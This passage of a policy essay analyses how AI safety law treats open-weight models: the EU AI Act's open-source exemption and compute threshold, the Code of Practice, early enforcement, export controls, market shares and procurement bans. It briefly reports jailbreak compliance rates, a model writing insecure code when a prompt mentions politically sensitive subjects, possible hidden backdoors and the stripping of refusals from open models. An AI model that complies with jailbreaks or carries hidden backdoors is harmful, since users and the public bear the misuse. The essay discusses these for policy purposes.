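Finally, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information, including the model's capabilities, its limitations and what others need to build it into a product. Much of this would have gone into the documents for other companies anyway, so the exemption saves less work than it appears to. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the conditions differently.

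### The cliff at 10^25 operations

The exemption in the European Commission's *Article 53* excludes models "with systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this category, and the Commission can add others. Under the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open-source licence "should not be considered to be a sufficient reason" to excuse the developer of such a model.

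The model in the earlier example, with 100 billion weights, took 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion fragments of text. Training it on 17 trillion fragments would have taken 1.02 × 10^25 operations and exceeded the threshold.

| Duty | Closed model, 9 × 10^24 | Open-source model, 9 × 10^24 | Either, 1.02 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
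| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No, beyond the published usage information | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
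| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | No | No | Yes |

Training on 13% more text takes the closed developer from five duties to ten and the open one from two to ten. At the price SB 1047 implied, $100 million for 10^26 operations, the larger model costs about $10 million to train. If evaluating an open model costs $5 million, as in the earlier example, crossing the threshold adds 50% to the project's cost. A developer in this position might well stop at 15 trillion fragments of text and spend the money on better data instead, which could give it an equally capable model with none of the safety duties.

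The cliff is not all a tax on openness. Preparing documents and appointing a representative cost an open developer about what they cost a closed one. The tax, if there is one, comes from the extra testing that the risk duties require of an open developer. That testing is worthwhile near the frontier, but by late 2026 a model just above 10^25 operations may be a long way behind. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25. (Meta has until August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act, because it was on the market before August 2025.)

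A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue in the same notice that the extra duties should not apply because the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it tells the developer. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. A closed developer can start selling access while it waits and adjust later. An open developer would be wiser to hold the weights back until it has an answer, so a slow decision delays its release more.

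The developer also has to make a strange argument, which compares the model with the frontier rather than with a fixed level of danger. Most estimates put the best open models two to seven months behind the best closed ones, so their developers can say with some justification that these models do not match the most advanced ones. The Commission might reply that a few months make no difference. But if the frontier moves far enough ahead, a model that could help a novice make a pathogen might qualify for exemption from the safety duties only because a closed model is better at it. A rule based on the harm a model could do would avoid this.

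If the Commission designates a distilled model that falls below the threshold six months after its release, the developer owes a full risk assessment for weights it can no longer change. The Commission should then ask only for the steps the developer can still take.

### What the Code of Practice asks above the line

An open developer above the threshold can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed the chapter would bind about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

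The final *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) has ten commitments on safety and security. Most of the work comes before release. The developer writes a framework for managing severe risks, works out how its model could cause them, evaluates the model, sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable and decides whether to go ahead. It must then send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting the model on the market. It must also assign responsibility for risks within the company and keep records.

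An open developer can do all of that. The commitments on monitoring, incidents and safeguards continue after release and raise the difficulties already described. Openness matters most in the decision on acceptable risk, because the criteria of a developer that relies on filters may allow it to sell access to a model but not to publish its weights.

The security commitment suits open models better. It ends when the developer publishes the weights, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one people can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Such a model must still go through the whole evaluation process, although the drafters could have used the same comparison there. Doing so, with the precautions suggested earlier for automatic clearance, would remove most of the tax on models far behind the frontier.

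Small and medium-sized companies may put less detail in their reports. This relief depends on the developer's size, so it helps closed start-ups as much as open ones.

Signing the Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, signed it and Meta did not. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. According to the guidelines, it may also receive more requests for information.

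### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

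More than thirty companies received a request for information, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Ten is within the range that the Code's drafters assumed, which suggests that the Commission is not yet pursuing every developer above 10^25 operations.

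Mondaq reports that the copyright questions went to companies that had not published a training-data summary. The open-source exemption does not remove the duty to publish one. The safety questions covered, among other things, how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. A developer that has published its weights can answer this only for its own service.

The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that Virkkunen did not name, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Most leading Chinese labs publish weights, so some requests have probably reached open-weight developers. A request is a preliminary step and doesn't mean that the Commission suspects a breach. Nothing so far shows how the Commission would apply the risk duties to published weights.

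On 11 September, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about OpenAI's agents. He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. For open models, a reporting channel may be more useful, because nobody can recall their copies. Mätzler mentions that the AI Office has opened one for companies that build on other developers' models, and those companies see failures that the original developer never hears about.

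### When an exemption makes models more open

One purpose of an exemption is to encourage developers to share their models. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, use game theory to work out when an exemption would do this. In their two-player game, a "generalist" has built a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" may adapt it to a particular field, such as law.

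The regulator moves first. It sets a threshold θ on a scale of openness from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open), and a cost p that the generalist must pay if its model falls below the threshold. A model at or above θ counts as open and is exempt, which saves the generalist p. The generalist and the specialist then bargain over how to divide the revenue. Next, the generalist chooses how open to make the model, or withdraws it. Finally, the specialist decides how much to improve the model, which costs less if the model is more open.

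Opening a model costs the generalist its preparation for release and some of the revenue it would have earned from selling access. In return it gains some reputation and no longer has to pay for all the computing that users need. Qiu and colleagues find that the exemption makes a generalist open a model it would otherwise have kept closed when

p > θ × (α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁)

Here α₀ is the original model's performance, which also determines the cost of preparing the model for release, and α₁ is its performance after the specialist has improved it. Per unit of performance, δ is the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model, ε is the generalist's reputational reward for openness, and c is the cost of running the model.

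Some invented values show how this works. Let δ be 0.5, ε 0.15 and c 0.05. If the original model's performance is 1 and the threshold is 0.2, the specialist raises performance to about 1.06, and the exemption has to be worth more than 0.26 to change the generalist's mind. With a stricter threshold of 0.4, it has to be worth more than 0.54. With the threshold back at 0.2 and a model of performance 5, it has to be worth more than 1.30. An exemption worth 0.3 would therefore open the weaker model at the easier threshold and neither of the others. (This holds the division of revenue fixed, whereas in the full game the players bargain over it in light of the rule.)

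If the cost is too low to change its decision, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed. If the cost and the threshold are both very high, the generalist withdraws the model. Between these extremes, the rule can leave both players better off if the model is weak, because the specialist improves it enough to increase what they share. If the model is strong, the specialist gains at the generalist's expense.

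A generalist that opens its model because of the rule opens it only as far as the threshold requires. So a regulator that wants training data published has to include that in the definition of "open" and offer an exemption valuable enough to outweigh what the generalist loses by publishing the data.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The game has only one developer and one specialist, who know each other's costs. It measures openness with a single number, although a developer might publish its weights and hide its data, or do the reverse. Revenue rises in proportion to performance, and the specialist's costs rise with the square of the improvement. The original model's performance is fixed before the regulator acts, so a developer cannot avoid the rule by training a smaller model, as it could under the EU's threshold. Most importantly, the game leaves out the risk of misuse. It treats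 more openness and better performance as generally good, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a real regulator would have to consider safety. The game can therefore help predict whether an exemption will lead to more open releases, but not whether those releases are desirable.

Applied to Europe, the game suggests that the exemption probably changes few decisions about whether to release a model openly. It spares developers two sets of documents and the appointment of a representative, a small saving compared with the revenue from a successful closed model. The saving disappears above 10^25 operations, which is where a developer in the game would need the largest one. Most of the benefit presumably goes to developers who would have published their models anyway.

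### Exemptions in export controls

Export controls have a stronger kind of exemption. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but left published weights uncontrolled. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to a bank in Brazil, but not to post them on the internet, where anyone could download them, including criminals and foreign armies.

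The department had reasons for this apparently absurd result. Nobody was known to have published a model above the threshold at the time, and officials judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the moment. Very few companies would have used the loophole, since publishing a frontier model to avoid a licence means giving away the product they wanted to sell. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, which was fair to closed developers and consistent with regulating by marginal risk. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

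The exemption was safe only while open models were well behind closed ones. If a lab with no interest in selling access had trained the most capable model, it could have published the weights under the rule, and every weaker closed model would then have been exempt too.

China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A new model isn't public until its developer posts it, so a first release might still need a licence, although an easier one to get. The American rule did not restrict publishing, but the Chinese draft may let the government decide which models its companies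 publish. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the final wording could affect the world's supply of them more than anything in the EU's exemption.

### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, reduces the duties on open-source organisations without removing them. A manufacturer that sells a product must assess its security risks, show that it meets the Act's requirements and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act creates a separate category, "open-source software stewards", for organisations such as software foundations that give long-term support to free software that others use commercially.

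A steward has to adopt a policy for secure development and for handling flaws, cooperate with the authorities, and report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in developing the software. It cannot be fined for breaking these rules. Individual volunteers who only contribute code have no duties. A company that builds the software into a product and sells it takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole product. Most of the Act applies from December 2027, so there is little experience yet of how the arrangement works.

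It gives the steward only duties that a steward can carry out, and places the expensive duties on a company that earns money from the software. A research collaboration like BigScience would fit the steward role well. A company like Moonshot, which sells access to its own model, looks more like a manufacturer.

The arrangement would not be enough for a frontier model, though. It works because a manufacturer normally stands between the free software and the public, and because an update can repair most flaws. No manufacturer stands between a downloaded model and a criminal who runs it privately, and the criminal will not install an update that restores the model's refusals. For a model that might be dangerous, a steward's duties would have to include testing before release. The collaboration would still be spared the continuing duties, which it may not exist long enough to perform.

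### The case for and against exempting open models

People who favour exemptions argue that open models benefit others and that many open developers have little revenue to pay for compliance. Both points are true, but neither justifies an exemption by itself. The benefits count only where the duty would have stopped a release. A law can help poor developers directly, whereas an exemption for open models would also cover rich companies such as Meta.

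Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's recognition of open source but warns developers that its exemptions "are not blank cheques". An exemption from safety duties would be closer to a blank cheque. In the earlier example of a laboratory test, the developer could safely sell access to its model but not publish the weights, because a modified version gave novices too much help. If open models were exempt from the test, the developer would have to pay for testing to sell access, which it could later withdraw, but could irreversibly publish the weights without testing them. A lab with little revenue to lose might publish the weights to avoid the test.

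The other danger is that companies will relabel models as open source to gain the exemption. Qiu and colleagues note that companies already face criticism for calling models open source while hiding essential parts of how they made them. The Commission's strict conditions on licences and payment are a reasonable defence against this when the exemption covers paperwork. They would make no sense as conditions for exemption from a safety duty, because a licence has no effect on what a model can do. If Moonshot deleted its $20 million clause, Kimi K3.1 Pro would come closer to qualifying as open source and more companies would host it, but it would be just as good at hacking.

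An exemption can also leave a regulator short of information. The Commission needs to know which models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are unexpectedly capable before it can designate them. The developer's own test results would be an obvious source, but they are part of the technical documentation that the Act excuses open-source developers from keeping.

### When a reduced duty works better than none

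This comparison of a full duty, a reduced duty and an exemption uses the figures from the earlier worked example. Testing an open model costs $5 million and prevents $11 million of expected harm if the model is near the frontier, or $1.1 million if it is far behind. If the testing duty stops one release in twenty, and each lost release would have been worth $60 million to the public, the expected loss is $3 million per model.

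A reduced duty would require the developer to test a modified version of the model, but only for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would drop most of the reports. In this example, the duty costs $2 million, prevents $9 million of harm if the model is near the frontier or $0.9 million if it is far behind, and stops one release in fifty.

| Duty on the open developer | Cost of complying | Expected loss from stopped releases | Net benefit near the frontier | Net benefit far behind it |
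|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $5m | $3m | $3m | −$6.9m |
| Reduced | $2m | $1.2m | $5.8m | −$2.3m |
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The reduced duty is best near the frontier, because the parts it drops would have cost $4.8 million and prevented only $2 million of harm. An exemption is best far behind the frontier. The ranking near the frontier would change if the reports prevented more harm than this, or if even the lighter tests drove away many developers. If the tests stopped one release in eight, the expected loss would be $7.5 million, and an exemption would be better than the reduced duty.

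So a drafter should decide what to excuse one duty at a time. An open developer needn't write a separate manual if it has published the same information, and shouldn't have to monitor copies it cannot see. It can still test a dangerous model before release. A statute could put it like this:

> A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use need not prepare separate documents containing the same information or monitor copies it does not operate. The developer shall publish the amount of computing used in training, the results of any tests for listed capabilities, and a contact for reports. Publication does not excuse a developer from any test required before release.

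By design, the exemption does not depend on the type of licence, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would get the same relief as a model with no restrictions. Some open-source advocates would object that the law should reward freer licences. It could do so through grants or public contracts, where a mistake about who deserves the reward costs money but does not let a dangerous model go untested.

The clause does not remove the sudden jump in duties under the EU's rules, which comes from attaching every duty to one threshold. The two-stage approach suggested earlier would help more, because crossing the threshold would at first trigger only the tests. The developer training on 17 trillion tokens would then pay for one round of tests, or perhaps only for a comparison if its model is well behind the frontier.

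## What regulation has done to open releases

If existing duties tax openness heavily, developers' releases should show some signs that they have stopped training early to stay under a legal threshold or kept weights private because complying would cost too much. The clearest case so far is Meta's exclusion of Europeans from some of its Llama models, which Meta blamed on privacy rules, not an AI safety duty.

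### What the evidence would look like

After a duty takes effect, developers might withhold weights, publish them later, exclude a region in the licence or weaken the model before release. They also do these things for other reasons, so the useful comparison is with models or places the duty does not cover.

In an invented example, a duty covers models above a compute threshold. In the year before it takes effect, developers publish the weights of 10 of the 20 new models above the threshold and 25 of the 50 below it. A year later they publish 6 of 20 above and 20 of 50 below. The open share has fallen by 20 percentage points above the threshold and by 10 below it. Whatever caused the fall among the smaller models probably affected the larger ones too, so the duty may account for only the remaining 10 points or so, which is two models. A difference that small could easily be chance. And if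 those two models would have helped novices make a pathogen, keeping them closed was the duty's purpose and isn't evidence that it taxes openness.

Another test is whether open models cluster just below the threshold of 10^25 training operations more than closed models do. They should if crossing it is expensive for open developers, much as French firms cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which labour law gets stricter. But outsiders can't easily check, because many developers keep their training compute secret.

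The American thresholds have probably had little effect on open models yet, because the models are too small. On 15 October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, which it called the most powerful open-weight model any American company had released. It uses 42 billion weights at a time, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Assuming six operations per weight for each token, a common rule of thumb, training it past the American threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 400 trillion tokens, far more than developers are known to use. Reinforcement learning adds an unknown amount of computation. The European threshold is much closer, at about 40 trillion tokens.

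### Meta's European exclusion

In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Daniel Ek of Spotify jointly complained that European privacy rules were holding back open AI. According to OODA Loop's *Meta and Spotify CEOs criticize AI regulation in the EU* (2024), Meta said that regulators had stopped it from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and that it would withhold its next multimodal Llama, which could interpret images, from EU customers because regulators had not made their position clear.

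Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) gives people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, though they may use products that contain them. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an American company may build on these models, let developers in its EU office work on them and sell the result to Europeans. A start-up based in Paris may not build on them, so the exclusion held back European developers without keeping the models away from European users.

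The AI Act is an unlikely cause, because its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year after Meta's announcement. Rules on training data also apply to closed developers, and Meta's hosted assistant did not reach the EU until March 2025. Openness may still have made the problem worse, since a company cannot correct downloaded copies after a successful privacy complaint, but the problem Meta cited was access to data.

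Meta later dropped the exclusion for at least one model. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which excludes no region, as described in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The European Commission had gained its enforcement powers eight days earlier, which suggests that fear of the AI Act may not have caused the exclusion. But Glimmer has only 30 billion weights, so it is probably below the threshold for safety duties. Muse Spark Open is a better test, and one of its hosts is the Dutch company Nebius, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. That suggests Meta did not exclude European companies from it either, unless Nebius has a separate agreement.

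### Meta's turn to closed models and back

Meta's wider strategy also moved in the opposite direction from the law.

| Date | Meta's decision | Safety duties in force |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg becomes more cautious about open-sourcing | None yet for frontier models in the EU or California |
| April 2026 | Launches Muse Spark as a closed model | EU duties since August 2025, California's since January 2026 |
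| August 2026 | Publishes Muse Glimmer and promises a larger open model | The same, with EU enforcement since 2 August |
| October 2026 | Publishes Muse Spark Open but keeps its stronger Muse Wonder closed | The same |

Meta became more closed when few regulatory duties applied, then more open as the number of duties grew. It could have been anticipating those duties in 2025, but it gave other reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg cited safety risks, and Ben Brooks (AI Frontiers) noted that Meta had also delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth. ot.gr (2026) attributes the change of strategy to the reception of Llama 4. A company has less to gain from publishing its next model if its last open model disappointed people.

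Meta's return to openness had commercial motives too. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the company wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and stand out from closed rivals. The White House's exemption for open models can't have prompted the decision. Companies saw it on 4 August, six days before Meta's announcement, but Axios had already reported in April that Meta planned to resume open releases (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

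Zuckerberg blamed policy for making American open models less competitive. AFP's *Meta releases new AI model as Zuckerberg lays out vision* (2026) reports the complaint that American labs must comply with restrictions on training data that foreign labs escape, and ot.gr adds restrictions on distillation. These may well be real burdens that put American developers at a disadvantage, but they don't tax openness, because they raise the cost of training a model whether or not the developer publishes it.

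Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI lab, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, TechCentral.ie reports. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify it, and checked it against the company's own release criteria. An outsider who saw only the delay and the weaker model might attribute them to a law rather than to Meta's choices.

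### Mistral, Amazon, OpenAI and Moonshot

Mistral, which is based in Paris, is as exposed to European law as any large open developer. It offered its trillion-parameter Large 4 through its own service on 6 October 2026, promised the weights by the end of the month and published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. That was a wait of 23 days. Moonshot, in Beijing, waited 12 days between selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. The 11-day difference is too small to blame on European law, and a developer has an obvious commercial reason to sell access before anyone else can.

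Mistral has not disclosed whether Large 4 counts as posing systemic risk in the EU. The model uses about 52 billion weights at a time, so it would cross the training-compute threshold if trained on about 32 trillion tokens. Anyone who wants to offer the model as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral, and this requirement probably disqualifies the model from the AI Act's open-source exemption. Mistral apparently valued the licensing revenue more than the exemption's relief from paperwork, as the game described earlier would predict.

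Amazon released its open-weight Ergo in December 2026, 11 months after California's law took effect. By Raschka's count, Ergo was about six months behind the closed frontier, so its release is weak evidence of how a frontier duty would affect a stronger model. Amazon also rents out computers for running open models, so it can earn money from Ergo without charging for the weights.

The release of OpenAI's gpt-oss was a small natural experiment. The AI Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market got two more years to comply. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August. Releasing it four days earlier would have given OpenAI the extra time, so either the duties mattered little to the company or other considerations mattered more. The duties at stake were probably light, since gpt-oss seems to have taken fewer than 10^25 operations to train. OpenAI had also postponed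 the release for safety tests that no law required. Brooks writes that OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than its closed models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later.

Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the kind of weakening that critics of regulation predict. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks might have contributed, but so might fear of sanctions or a wish not to arm criminals. Chinese policy is a further complication, because Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to its best models in July, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, and published draft export controls on 16 October. The draft did not stop Moonshot from releasing the weights less than three weeks later.

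Older models may be better evidence than new ones of why labs keep weights closed. A replaced model earns its developer little, and releasing it adds little risk once people can download something better. Yet the leading labs rarely release the weights of their replaced models, which the Manhattan Institute attributes partly to fear of distillation. If that is right, relaxing safety duties would not lead labs to release many of these models.

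Most of the licensing and liability bills that Brooks blames for chilling open development never became law, and the release decisions he describes were voluntary. This also limits how far the cases above can show that regulation is harmless to open releases, since they involve only light duties, mostly less than 18 months old. A reporting requirement can leave releases untouched where an approval requirement would stop them, and a lab that quietly abandons an open model leaves no record.

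### What market shares can and cannot show

People who think regulation is hurting American open models often point to the growth of Chinese ones. Several counts support that growth. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites a figure for American use from the House chairmen's report of November 2026. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, gives shares for Vercel in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. Vercel, like OpenRouter, passes developers' requests to models.

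| What was counted | Period | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | February 2025 to February 2026 | Chinese 41%, American 36.5% | Manhattan Institute |
| OpenRouter traffic | Late 2024 | Chinese open models 1.2% | Manhattan Institute |
| OpenRouter traffic | Peaks in 2025 | Chinese open models nearly 30% | Manhattan Institute |
| OpenRouter traffic | April 2026 | Chinese labs over 45% | Manhattan Institute |
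| OpenRouter traffic from the US | August 2026 | Open models 60%, mostly Chinese | Uren |
| Vercel traffic | 25 August 2026 | Open models 54% | Global Times |

These numbers measure different things. A download may lead to millions of requests or none. Routing services attract developers who like to compare prices, and their data omit companies that run models on their own machines. The open share on Vercel was 62% on 22 August and 54% three days later, so a single day's figure means little. Counts of modified versions also vary between sources. In August 2025, Brooks put the count at 160,000 for Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 for Meta's Llama. The Manhattan Institute later gave 151,448 for Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, which implies only about 58,000 for Meta.

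Timing is a stronger reason to doubt that the law is to blame. Chinese models' share on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% to nearly 30% before California's statute took effect in January 2026, while no American frontier law was in force. The AI Act can't easily explain the rise either, because it also covers Chinese models sold in Europe.

Price is a better explanation. Uren cites the chairmen's finding that American models cost up to 30 times more per token (a fragment of text) than Chinese ones. That overstates the gap for some buyers, because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same job. Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3 only about 10% cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. Airbnb told the committees that it also valued the flexibility of open models. Neither the lower price nor the flexibility depends on a safety law.

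Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Restrictive terms often protect revenue, as Mistral's do in France and Moonshot's do in China, and Meta's Llama licence restricted very large competitors years before any frontier law. The gap could therefore reflect commercial interests as well as American companies' fear of liability.

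### When use moves abroad

Leakage occurs when a duty binds domestic developers but not foreign ones, and people switch to foreign models. In the earlier worked example, testing a model near the frontier cost $3 million more under open release and prevented $8 million more harm. If a share L of the misuse moves to foreign models that are just as useful to criminals, the duty prevents only $8 million × (1 − L). That equals the extra $3 million cost when L is 62.5%. Above that share, the extra cost exceeds the extra harm prevented, and the same duty becomes a tax on openness.

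The result can be worse than having no duty. Suppose a domestic model would have enabled $10 million of harm. If 80% of its misuse moves to a foreign model that makes each misuse 50% more damaging, and the rest stops, total harm rises to $12 million. Weak safeguards on foreign models make this conceivable. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests that used common jailbreaking tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. But a capable criminal can also remove the refusals from an American open model, so the difference matters mainly for casual misuse.

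Market shares are a poor guide to L because most of the traffic comes from legitimate businesses. If a law drives a call centre from an American open model to Qwen, an American developer loses business, but nobody is in more danger from criminals. Leakage reduces protection only when the people the duty was meant to stop also switch. They probably would, since switching is easy and they have no compliance department to prevent it. Whether the foreign models can do what they want depends on how far behind those models are.

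### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

Governments can regulate foreign models through the domestic companies that offer them. Airbnb said that the Chinese open models it used ran only through approved American service providers, according to Outlook India. A law could forbid those providers from offering a capable model that hasn't been tested to the domestic standard. A foreign developer that wanted American customers would then have a reason to pay for the test.

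The cost of mandatory testing depends on whether hosts can share test results. Seven services offered Muse Spark Open when Meta released it. If each had to spend $5 million testing the model, the total would be $35 million, and most would presumably drop it. A single test covering all seven would cost $5 million, but without a rule on who pays, each host might wait for another to go first. A public register of tested weights, with later hosts repaying part of the first one's cost, would address both the duplicate testing and the waiting.

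Even then, open developers would bear more of this burden than closed ones, because a closed developer usually chooses its own hosts and can share the cost with them privately. The burden would be greatest for developers of obscure models. Every host might refuse to pay for a university's model with 200 regular users, so the duty should apply only to models that pass the capability screen. The duty would not cover copies that companies or criminals run privately.

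Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced an interim rule for cloud companies, intended to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely. The rule could slow the training of Chinese models, but it gives their developers no reason to test them.

### Procurement bans

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report with 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) describes an earlier, similar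 bill, and an order made public in October 2026 had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies.

A ban on government purchases is legally safer than a general ban. Outlook India reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC an outright ban on models freely available online could conflict with the First Amendment. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security both considered procurement rules more workable. Remler also thought the administration might worry about harming start-ups that rely on Chinese models.

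These bans protect the organisation using the model, whereas most frontier duties, such as testing for help with biological weapons, protect everybody else. There is some evidence of danger to users. The Manhattan Institute cites a CrowdStrike finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet. It also acknowledges that nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese model contains a backdoor planted by the state. Uren finds the chairmen's account of the risks vague, and notes that DoorDash already treats its models' outputs as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files. Checking the files can't reveal what the original developer put in the weights, but distrusting the outputs gives some protection against anything harmful there.

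American open developers could gain government customers from a ban on Chinese models, but some could lose them. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are also built on Chinese models. If the ban covers every derivative, those developers would have to start again from a different base model. If it exempts derivatives, a contractor could fine-tune a Chinese model for $500 and call it American. Testing the finished model for insecure code and hidden behaviour would be a fairer condition. No test can rule out a well-hidden backdoor, however, so a ban is easier to defend for military systems than for a contractor's help desk.

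The prospect of a ban may be enough to change companies' behaviour. Anysphere's Cursor business told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint. Uncertainty about foreign models affects a company's planning in much the same way as uncertainty about domestic liability.

### Testing across borders

Common tests would deal with leakage most directly, because every developer would face the same duty. They would also save open developers money. If four governments each required a $5 million test, a developer would pay $20 million to publish in all four places, but only $5 million if the governments accepted one another's results.

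Once a developer has published a model's weights, any government can test the model without the developer's cooperation, and hosts can use the results. Testing before release needs the developer's consent, and probably its government's. Moonshot would have good reason not to give unreleased weights to an American agency while Washington was threatening sanctions. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Beijing warned of reprisals if the United States penalised Chinese AI companies. A more realistic arrangement would let each country test its own developers' models by a shared method, and let others check some of the results after release. Cheating would still be possible, but outsiders could often detect it once the model was published.

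### Paying for openness

Governments can also help open developers without relaxing any safety duty. Representative Gabe Evans's September bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times calls this a double standard. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the criticism is fair if officials publish the faults of Chinese models and not those of American ones. Publishing the same tests for both would be more useful to buyers, and American developers might do well. In the 2025 government evaluation, gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

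The House chairmen propose a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. The shared facilities would reduce the extra $3 million that testing an open model costs in the worked example. Public computing would help developers with little revenue, whatever safety duties applied to them. Lawful access for training amounts to licensed distillation, and closed labs would want payment for it. Many of the companies behind the July letter would welcome most of this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reports that they asked for more computing for start-ups and researchers, public investment in datasets and evaluation, and a policy that does not treat all distillation as theft.

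The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies antitrust protection, rather than a subsidy, in return for scheduled open releases. Companies want the protection because antitrust law is too unclear for their lawyers to let researchers simply contact counterparts at other companies about security threats, as Just Security explains. The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular, and Meta's changes of direction since 2025 support this argument.

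The trade works only if the protection is worth more to a lab than the revenue it loses by publishing. If regulators issued clear guidance that made cooperation safe without requiring labs to publish anything, labs would have little reason to accept the trade. Those that did accept would probably publish the weakest model that met the terms, so the agreement would have to define "capable", perhaps by comparison with the best model people can already download. The institute itself thinks only a narrow range of models are strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the labs' intellectual property.

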